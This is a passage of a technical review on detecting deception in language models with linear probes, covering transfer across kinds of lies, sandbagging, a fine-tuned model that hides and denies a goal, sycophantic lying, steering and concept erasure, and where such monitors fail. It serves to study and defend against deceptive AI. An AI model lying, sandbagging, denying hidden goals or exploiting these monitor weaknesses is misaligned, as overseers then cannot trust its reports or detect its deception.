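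Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data varies most, and searched the top 100 for those that transferred best. They used labelled target examples to choose the components, but still trained the probe's weights only on Roleplaying. With about 15 components, the probe's score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set, and with about 14 it rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most worked little better than the full activations.

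These figures are an upper bound, because a real overseer would not have the target labels. When a language model instead chose the components by reading the training examples at each component's two extremes, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The experiment still shows that a probe can fail to transfer even when its training data contains a direction that would have transferred.

### Lies that reverse the ranking

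Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies, all of which open models produced themselves. The lies differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a 2026 follow-up, describes how detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another, particularly when a reader could not spot the lie from the transcript alone.

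In the follow-up, researchers added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data and tested the probes on four datasets from the original benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, at layers 20% and 66% through the network.

| Lie in the test set | Transferred linear probe (20% / 66%) | Probe trained on the test set's own lies (20% / 66%) |
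|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a question on a dangerous subject | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The two kinds of probe read different tokens. The right-hand column comes from a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", to which the experimenters supplied the answer "No". The question alone cannot explain the gap, because a probe trained on the original data and applied to the same follow-up answer scored only 0.42 and 0.12 on denials of dangerous knowledge.

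An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe separates lies from honest replies well but scores them in the wrong direction, and reversing it would give 0.87. The researchers conclude that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial made under safety pressure. A more ordinary possibility is that the probe, which was trained partly on fabrications, learned to respond to confident detail. In this test set, the model lies by claiming not to know something and answers honestly by admitting that it does, so confident detail would be more common in the honest replies.

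In a prover, a sneaky solution and a knowing bluff from the helpful role are both confident worked solutions that end in a number, so a cue of this kind would not reverse between them. Transfer between a prover's roles could therefore be easier than transfer across Liars' Bench, though for a reason that has little to do with deception.

The size of the reversal also depends on the model. For Google's Gemma-2-27B, the same type of probe scored 0.35 on denials of dangerous knowledge. Replacing the ordinary activations with SAE latents lowered this score to 0.31, and across the other three test sets the latents did about as well as the activations. Splitting the activations into sparse features did not by itself produce a deception signal that transferred.

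### One general probe or several matched ones

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines which training choices determine whether a probe transfers. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. In an analysis of variance, which divides the spread in the scores among its possible causes, the wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

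Sixteen of the prompt pairs described particular kinds of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff or a forgery. The researchers compared them on ten datasets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain comes from choosing the probe in hindsight, after running all the specialised probes on a dataset and keeping the best one. Some of these probes will have come first by luck, so the researchers also picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. They also wrote new test scenarios for each of the sixteen kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases and was among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected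 by chance. The specialised probes therefore do correspond to kinds of deception, but only loosely. Even the matched probes fell well short of probes trained on the target datasets, nine of which reached at least 0.993.

The same data also contains evidence of shared features. Scores from six of the specialised probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at about 0.85 on average. Their prompts described different kinds of deception but seem to have picked out nearly the same signal. This fits the mixed account, in which different kinds of misleading output share some features and also have some of their own.

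In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and was asked whether Boeing had known about faulty software before two crashes. It answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe may respond to answers that depart from what the role calls for. If so, in prover experiments it might flag a sneaky prover for accidentally giving a correct solution.

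A prover has only one sneaky prompt, so a probe trained on it reflects a single, effectively random choice of wording. Probes trained on Kirchner and colleagues' study-aid prompt and Kim and Lee's openly deceptive one could differ greatly in quality, even on the same network. Training a separate probe on each of several paraphrases of the sneaky prompt would show how much the result depends on wording.

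*Telling FIBS* instead trains one probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on as many kinds of falsehood as possible. Most of the falsehoods in its training data contradict something earlier in the same transcript. The paper also tests the probe on a harder task, catching lies about a goal that appears nowhere in the transcript.

One of the test models is the nearest published case to a role-conditioned prover. It is Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, fine-tuned to behave differently depending on the system prompt. If the prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies having this goal when asked. For free customers, it behaves like the original model.

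The researchers asked the model about the Bird Labs goal and about other goals it did not have. Under the enterprise prompt, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Under the free prompt, the AUROC for denials of the Bird Labs goal was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-customer role may sincerely "believe" it has no hidden goal.

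If that is right, the same denial can be a lie in one role and honest in the other, even though the weights are identical. An experimenter who found a lie signal only in the sneaky role could easily and wrongly conclude that the two roles represent deception separately, when the helpful prover might simply not have been lying.

Internal access did not add much in this experiment. The probe compared two possible replies, "Yes" and "No", to the question "Did you respond truthfully?" Its median AUROC over eight fine-tuned models was 0.908, against 0.913 for comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to the two replies. On a model trained to hide its mathematical ability, the probe scored only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour.

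### Instructed and spontaneous lies in one model

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (August 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a sneaky lie and a knowing lie in the helpful role. It tests one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The instructed prompts tell the model to fabricate, omit something or be honest, while the spontaneous prompts only give it an incentive to mislead. Instructed replies were labelled according to the instruction, and GPT-4.1 mini judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive.

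At layer 35, on the tokens of the reply, the deception directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. Projecting out the direction that separates the two settings raised these values. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, they were only 0.052 and 0.008.

A cosine of about 0.5 may sound low, but it can allow good transfer. Suppose that lies shift the activations by a distance $m$ along their own direction, and that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the cosine between the two directions is $\rho$, then

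$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, m}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe reaches 0.981 in its own setting and $\rho$ is 0.519, a probe along the other setting's direction should reach about 0.86. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which a cosine weighted by their covariance takes into account, so this is only a rough guide.

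The results depended on which kind of deception the probe was trained on and which kind it was tested on. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.980 | 0.999 |
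| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies worked less well on spontaneous ones, with a best score of 0.918 across the token combinations tried. The study also reports this result as 95.6% of the accuracy of a probe trained on spontaneous lies, which makes it look better than it is because guessing would already give 54% on the same scale.

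Probes probably transfer less well from instructed to spontaneous deception than the reverse because of how the data is labeled. In the instructed data, every deceptive reply follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous data, honest and deceptive replies both follow prompts with an incentive, so a probe has to detect something else. An overseer of a prover would need a probe to transfer in the weaker direction, from the sneaky role to the helpful one.

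When the probes had to distinguish types of deception, they transferred well in only one direction. A classifier trained on instructed replies correctly identified 99.5% of honest spontaneous replies, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. Random guessing among the three classes would get a third of each right. A classifier trained on spontaneous replies and tested on instructed ones correctly identified 94% of honest replies, 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. The classifier's cut-offs may partly explain the failure. If spontaneous lies produce a weaker version of the same signal, a classifier tuned to stronger examples will miss them.

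The steering experiment added each setting's direction to the activations at layers 19 to 32, or subtracted it from them. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, which worked better than the reply tokens. The judge then scored the new replies for deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Type | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction subtracted / added |
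|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 0.0 if told to be honest, 92.8 if told to deceive | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed | Omission | 1.1 if told to be honest, 80.2 if told to deceive | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

On the instructed prompts, the experiment subtracted directions when the prompt asked for deception and added them when it asked for honesty. Both directions had effects outside their own setting. The instructed direction was generally stronger, and the difference was greatest for fabrication. The instructed direction raised the fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, while the spontaneous direction raised it on honest instructed prompts only from 0 to 22.4. For omission, though, the spontaneous direction was slightly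 better on spontaneous prompts, at both causing and preventing it.

Few spontaneous prompts produced fabrication without steering, so a separate test used only those that did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The exact figures for the first two are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. A difference of three scenarios is too small to rank these two directions, but both clearly beat random ones.

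The study has one author, and its evidence depends heavily on the judge. On 120 replies, the judge and a human rater agreed 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission. The judge sometimes counted a reply as an omission because it left out details the user had not needed. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and their realism is unconfirmed.

Unlike the mathematics problems, every prompt here states the true fact, so a fabricated reply contradicts text the model has just read. The probes may be detecting that contradiction. In the flatmates' paint problem, the prompt doesn't state that three gallons are enough, so a sneaky solution contradicts only a calculation.

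### Why a direction can detect without controlling

Probes could barely detect spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, yet that was the best place to find a steering direction. The reason such a split is possible is that detection and control depend on different vectors. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest responses. A direction $w$ detects deception if $w\cdot\delta$ is large compared with the noise. Let $g(h)$ be the log-odds that a model in state $h$ goes on to deceive. Adding a small multiple of a direction $v$ changes these odds by about

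$$\Delta g \approx \lambda\, v\cdot\nabla g(h)$$

so $v$ controls deception if it lines up with the gradient $\nabla g$. The difference $\delta$ contains everything that accompanies a lie, including the words already on the page. The gradient contains only what the later layers use to choose the next ones.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines a related split between detecting hallucination and controlling it. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, makes up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones. But when the researchers took the difference between the average activations for invented and real names and added it to the model's activations, the model fabricated more. Multiplying an SAE latent that responded to unfamiliar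 names by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused to answer.

They also built directions from the model's output weights, using words that typically begin a refusal, a cautious reply or a confident answer. The detection direction and the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12. The difference of averages had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, compared with about ±0.02 expected by chance. Even the 0.12 may partly reflect the choice of words, because the two lists overlap, with "I" counting towards both directions and "The" counting against both.

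The two detection directions both separated real from invented names almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11. There is therefore no single detection direction, since many different directions can separate the same two groups in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The model puts code-formatting marks around structured data, and for this one behaviour, a single direction from the output weights both detected the marks and removed them. But a direction computed from activations was almost at right angles to it, so the angle between two directions does not show whether a behaviour can be steered. According to Galeone and colleagues, what matters is whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it, and only an intervention can identify such a direction.

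Where the model prepares its reply may also matter. Huan and colleagues traced instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B to a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. The model gathers information about the subject and the instruction to lie at these tokens, then uses it at around layer 13 to begin the answer. Disabling parts of the early and middle layers at these tokens often made the model tell the truth. This could explain why directions taken from the end of the prompt steer well, since directions taken from the reply describe a lie that is already under way.

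In a worked solution, a sneaky prover may make its false step a hundred tokens after the prompt ends. An experimenter should therefore try steering directions taken from the tokens just before that step as well as from the end of the prompt, and should choose the probe's tokens separately.

Successful steering across settings is also weaker evidence of a shared representation than it might seem. In Llama-3.1-70B, the instructed and spontaneous directions at the last prompt token were almost at right angles at layer 35, slightly above the layers where the experiment applied them. Yet subtracting either one made most fabricated replies honest. Two largely different directions can therefore have the same effect on behaviour.

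The result of such a test also depends on what counts as an effect. When Bajwa and Poesio steered their small Llama model on Roleplaying, its judgements of deception changed much more than its own behaviour. To measure the judgements, they had the model read an honest transcript and say whether the assistant in it was deceptive. At double strength, the difference-of-averages direction moved this judgement about a third of the way towards the one it gave for deceptive transcripts. To measure behaviour, they had the model write its own replies, which another model rated for deceptiveness from 1 to 10. Steering changed these ratings by at most 1.3 points.

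### Transfer between models and formats

A deception signal might even be shared between different models. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this with three small ones: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Their activations have different lengths and meanings, so a probe cannot move directly from one to another. Nyoma instead gave all three models the same 48 neutral prompts and described every activation by its similarity to the activations on those prompts:

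$$z(h) = \big(\cos(h,a_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(h,a_{48})\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's own activation on the $i$th neutral prompt. Every activation then becomes a list of 48 numbers, whichever model it came from.

A probe trained on one model's lies detected another's with an average AUROC of 0.933. Nyoma also changed how the lies were elicited, from role-play in a story to a bluffing game. When both the model and the format were new to the probe, the average was 0.821. That is surprisingly high for such different settings, but the probe could have detected the game rather than the lie, because both formats present the lie as part of a game, while the honest prompts in the basic comparison were short, direct questions.

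The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest prompts, so Nyoma added filler words to the honest ones to match. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler disturbed Phi-3's activations more than those of the other models, so the filler itself could have caused the drop. Nyoma treats the result for Phi-3 as unresolved.

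Steering Qwen by adding the deception direction produced no plausible lies in eight test cases. The correct answer seemed to disappear in all eight, but the replies were nonsense, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. Subtracting the direction did not restore the truth in any of eight deceptive replies. It would also be easy to mistake broken output for deception in a prover, since a steered model that can no longer do arithmetic gives wrong answers too. A wrong answer should count as a lie only if the solution is coherent and persuades the verifier.

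### What transfer between the roles would show

If a probe trained on lies in the sneaky role detects knowing lies in the helpful role with an AUROC of 0.9, the two roles are very unlikely to use wholly separate representations. This inference requires that the prompts are equal in length and that the right and wrong solutions come from the same problems. Running the same probe on the helpful role's honest mistakes would test whether it is picking up a general signal for bad arithmetic. If it scores those mistakes as high as the lies, it is detecting errors rather than lies.

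The probe would also need to transfer in both directions. If a probe trained on helpful lies works in the sneaky role but the reverse fails, the two roles probably share something that the sneaky training data obscures. The comparison between instructed and spontaneous lies seems to show a milder form of this asymmetry. The two-by-two design fixes the problem by adding correct solutions from the sneaky role to the training data.

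An AUROC near 0.5 means little until a probe trained on helpful lies has detected other helpful lies. If that probe fails too, the helpful lies may have no readable signal, or may not be lies at all. If it succeeds, the experimenter should search for a smaller set of components that transfers, as Yoo and Skapars did. The case for separate representations becomes strong only if that search also fails.

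A score well below 0.5 shows that the roles share some feature but that it has opposite meanings in them. That feature could be obedience, as the compliance hypothesis predicts, or the form of the answer. Such a reversal doesn't rule out a direction that works everywhere. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

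Steering can add evidence about causes, but it should be paired with a probe test. If subtracting the sneaky direction makes the helpful prover more truthful, the experimenter should check whether that direction also distinguishes true from false solutions in the helpful role. If it doesn't, the direction may not represent deception, and subtracting it may just interfere with lying at some later stage.

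All of these checks need labelled lies from the helpful role, which the false answer key described earlier could supply. A few dozen would be enough to estimate AUROC roughly, but training a comparison probe and searching for components that transfer would take hundreds.

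## Comparing directions by angle and by erasure

A probe can fail to transfer between two roles even when they share a signal, and good transfer doesn't rule out that each role also has a private signal. Suppose that a lie in role $r$ shifts the activations by 2 along a common direction $c$ and by 4 along a private direction $d_r$. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each. A difference-of-averages probe trained on sneaky lies then puts most of its weight on the sneaky role's private direction. It detects sneaky lies almost perfectly but has an AUROC of only 0.74 on helpful lies. A probe along $c$ would reach 0.92 in both roles.

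If the sizes are swapped, with a shift of 4 along $c$ and 2 along $d_r$, the sneaky probe reaches 0.99 on helpful lies even though the representation is only partly shared. A probe along the helpful role's private direction would still score 0.92 in the helpful role and 0.5 in the sneaky one.

Research on truth directions has the same ambiguity. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear classifiers to tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Classifiers for different tasks had little in common and did not transfer, so the researchers concluded that each task has its own geometry. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing angles. Across five models and three question sets, no two correctness directions had a cosine above 0.31.

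*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes the inference. It proposes that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for all kinds of statement to some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a blend of them.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The study covers five kinds of truth. Definitional statements are true by the meaning of their words, empirical ones report facts about the world, logical ones follow by inference, and fictional ones are true within a story, such as Frodo carrying the ring to Mordor. For ethical truth, the input pairs a description of an action with a verdict on whether it is wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false.

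The researchers also built a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model agrees with a user against its own view. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions and took its answers as its beliefs. They repeated each question with a biography in which the user claims expertise and prefers a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. The matching honest case has the same biography and question, but the user prefers the model's original answer. Llama switched answers on only 8.5% of questions.

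The expectation-inverted set is the closest to a sneaky prompt. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then give it a true or false statement. Like the sneaky prompt, this assigns a dishonest character and requests false statements. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. Unlike a prover, the model reads the statements instead of writing them and has no verifier to persuade.

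Each probe used layer 33 activations averaged over the reply, and scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

That score is below 0.5 because of how the statements were labeled. True statements counted as lies in the probe's training data, so it learned to rate them highly. Among ordinary facts, false statements count as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0. A probe that tracked departures from what the user expects would score near 1, since an ordinary user expects true statements. The actual score is closer to that of a truth probe.

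A prover experiment would label wrong solutions as lies in both roles. Relabelling the expectation-inverted set the same way would flip the probe's sign and change its score from 0.28 to 0.72. Llama therefore seems to have still separated true from false statements under the dishonest role, partly along the direction it uses for ordinary facts. This counts against the pure compliance hypothesis, which predicts a score below 0.5 with these labels. But 0.72 is far below the transfer scores among the five truth types, and obedience might explain some of the gap.

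Reversals can also come from the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on wording alone, without a model's activations. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it got every statement wrong in a set about which number is smaller. An earlier published probe on Llama-2-13B's activations had an accuracy of 0.07 on the same transfer, so the probe's failure might also come from surface wording.

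The result also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts classified such facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked false statements above true ones, but it transferred well in the middle layers. An experimenter who finds a reversal between a prover's roles should repeat the test at other layers, and with a classifier that sees only the text, before drawing conclusions from it.

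In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, which the researchers take as proof that general truth directions exist. They are right in the sense that a single direction can be used to detect truth in all the datasets. But the model itself may not have one shared signal, because a linear probe can add together several signals that are each specific to certain datasets.

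In the toy case, with a shift of 2 along $c$ and 4 along each private direction, a probe trained on both roles together scores 0.99 in each. If the shift along $c$ is removed and each private shift is lengthened to 4.5 to keep the total the same, the joint probe still scores 0.99. A prover probe that works in both roles after training on both therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the roles share features. Testing the joint probe on a kind of lie absent from its training data would be more informative.

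### An angle weighted by the data

The ordinary cosine treats every direction in activation space alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the Llama data, the effective number of dimensions was below 100, in a space of 8,192. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores, but they do affect its angle to other probes. The researchers therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how much each activation entry varies and which entries vary together:

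$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This quantity is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data. Take activations with two uncorrelated entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, so that $\Sigma$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$. For the probes $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$,

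$$\cos=\frac{1-25}{26}\approx-0.92,\qquad \cos_\Sigma=\frac{100-25}{100+25}=0.6$$

The two probes point in nearly opposite directions when compared by angle, but they mostly give high scores to the same examples because the first entry dominates both scores.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, while one trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truth.

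The low ordinary cosines in *Correctness Is a Direction* are therefore weak evidence for separate representations. The choice of angle cannot explain the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues found, but those failures could still come from probes that learned mostly private directions, as in the toy case.

The weighted cosine also has a higher chance level than the ordinary cosine. If the data effectively varies in only 100 dimensions, the weighted cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.1 in size, compared with 0.011 for the ordinary cosine. A weighted cosine of 0.1 between a prover's two lie directions would therefore be about what chance alone produces.

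Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between a transferred probe's average scores for lies and for honest replies, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the two groups are equally large, the scores are normally distributed and the best possible probe separates the groups very well, then

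$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

Here the weighted cosine compares the transferred probe with the best linear probe for the target data. The weighted cosine and the AUROC flatten out at a similar rate as $s$ grows, so their relationship is almost linear. A weighted cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, and a weighted cosine of about −0.38 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.28.

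The weighted cosine is another way of expressing the transfer score, because both depend only on $s$. A high weighted cosine alongside good transfer therefore counts as a single piece of evidence for a shared representation. Computing it still requires labelled lies in the helpful role, because the reference probe has to be trained on them. The weighted cosine is mainly useful for preventing a false conclusion from a low ordinary cosine.

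Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and 24 datasets, including some on gender and on general language tasks. The weighted cosine's $R^2$ stayed above 0.93, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference-of-averages probes, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, so a prover experiment should use logistic regression in each role for this comparison. It also needs the full covariance matrix, because a shortcut that ignored the correlations between entries lowered $R^2$ from 0.936 to 0.002 on the general language tasks.

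### Erasing a signal and looking for what remains

Concept erasure can reveal signals that a single probe misses. The experimenter removes one signal from the recorded activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and checks whether the new probe works.

One way to do this is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). The experimenter trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains another probe on what remains. The version in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) repeats these steps until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Each round yields one direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

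*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* adapts this into a procedure called Stratified INLP. In the first stage, the researchers trained probes on all the datasets together and projected out five general directions one after another. The first of these had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. In the second stage, they trained new probes on each dataset separately, using what remained of the activations. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

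The second-stage probes are good evidence for private signals, even among truth types that transfer well to each other. The first stage is less conclusive evidence for shared signals, because each general direction could again be a sum of private signals. The researchers acknowledge that INLP isn't an ideal eraser and chose it because it produces several directions at right angles to one another.

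With only two roles, the procedure could mislead. Suppose the sneaky and helpful signals are entirely separate and equally strong. The joint probe learns their sum, and projecting out the sum leaves only their difference. A new probe trained on sneaky lies would then rank helpful lies below honest responses, with an AUROC of about 0.02 if each role's lies shift the activations by 4 standard deviations. The erasure would cause this reversal, which could be mistaken for evidence that the two roles represent lying in opposite ways. The effect shrinks as the number of datasets grows, so a prover study using this method should add several other kinds of lie.

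INLP can also remove too much. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), researchers used it to remove the distinction between types of verb from BERT, an early language model. Afterwards, BERT could no longer tell verbs from other parts of speech either. A lie signal that vanishes after many rounds of INLP may likewise have been removed as a side effect.

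A gentler method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). It removes the linear relationship between the activations and a label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, it comes down to

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations and $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The vector $w$ is the best linear detector of the label, and each activation moves along $\delta$ by an amount that depends on its score. Afterwards, both groups have the same average. If the activations vary equally in every direction, $w$ is parallel to $\delta$, and the method becomes ordinary ablation of the difference-of-averages direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this equivalence for standardised data.

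Matching the averages does not remove every trace of the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe may still recover the label. Even a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5, because AUROC depends on how examples are ranked, not on their averages.

In the truthfulness study, the researchers used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time, then trained new probes on every dataset. Performance on the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data, so each of those types had a signal outside the part removed. But many of these probes now transferred differently, working on some types and failing on others depending on which type had been erased.

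The researchers summarised the pattern by fitting a model that divides the signal among groups of datasets. Directions shared by three to six datasets received the most capacity, and directions shared by all datasets or specific to one received less. The fit assumes that performance adds up across these groups, so the exact sizes are less reliable than the general finding of partial overlap.

A surviving signal shows that two kinds of lie don't share everything, but it can survive even if they share nearly everything. Suppose that lies in each role shift the activations by 5 standard deviations, and that the cosine between the two lie directions is $\rho=0.9$. If the noise is equal in all directions, erasing the sneaky direction leaves helpful lies with a shift of

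$$5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\approx2.2$$

A new probe on the helpful lies would still reach an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC hardly changes once a signal is strong, so an experimenter should compare the size of the shift before and after erasure to avoid mistaking this score for evidence of separation.

The most direct erasure test on a prover would fit the eraser on right and knowingly wrong solutions from the sneaky role, then apply it to solutions from the helpful role. If the roles share one signal, a new probe should be almost unable to tell the helpful role's right solutions from its knowingly wrong ones. The difference between them should stay about as large as before if the signals are separate. Fitting a second eraser on shuffled labels would show how much damage the method does by itself. No published study has tried this on a prover.

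### Steering and post-training

The general direction could be used to detect truth across many domains, but steering with it was a poor way to make a model more accurate. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased the gap by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced the gap by 0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%.

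The effects are small, and the test may favour the specific directions because most of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Nobody asked the model to lie in this experiment either, so it provides little evidence about whether a general direction could make a lying prover honest.

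*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar split in its secret-bit game, which involved deception. The experimenters steered a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals and measured how often it answered truthfully on rival trials where the bit was 1. Steering with a direction trained on both roles moved this rate only between 37% and 52%. A direction trained on ally trials alone moved it between 16% and 93%, although it was less accurate at reading out the truth. Because "1" was the truthful answer on all of these trials, the larger effect might reflect a push towards answering "1" rather than towards truthfulness.

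The truthfulness study also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with chat models, which are trained further as assistants (post-training). Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers conclude that post-training moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

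The evidence for this shift is mixed. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. They also trained new probes for each version of a model, so some of the difference could come from how they fitted the probes.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found more overlap between sycophancy and lying, and this overlap changed little after further training. In twelve open models, between 40% and 87% of the attention heads most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in judging false statements. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on factual judgements. Probes trained on sycophancy detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Training two models to be less sycophantic reduced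 their sycophancy by 93% and 46%, but changed probe transfer by less than 0.03.

The two studies measure different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Pandey compares prompts where the user states a wrong opinion with prompts where the user states a right one, and reads the activations before the model replies. A probe could succeed by detecting that the user's claim is false. The truthfulness study compares replies where the model abandons its own answer with replies where it keeps it. A model could well use different signals for other people's errors and its own lies.

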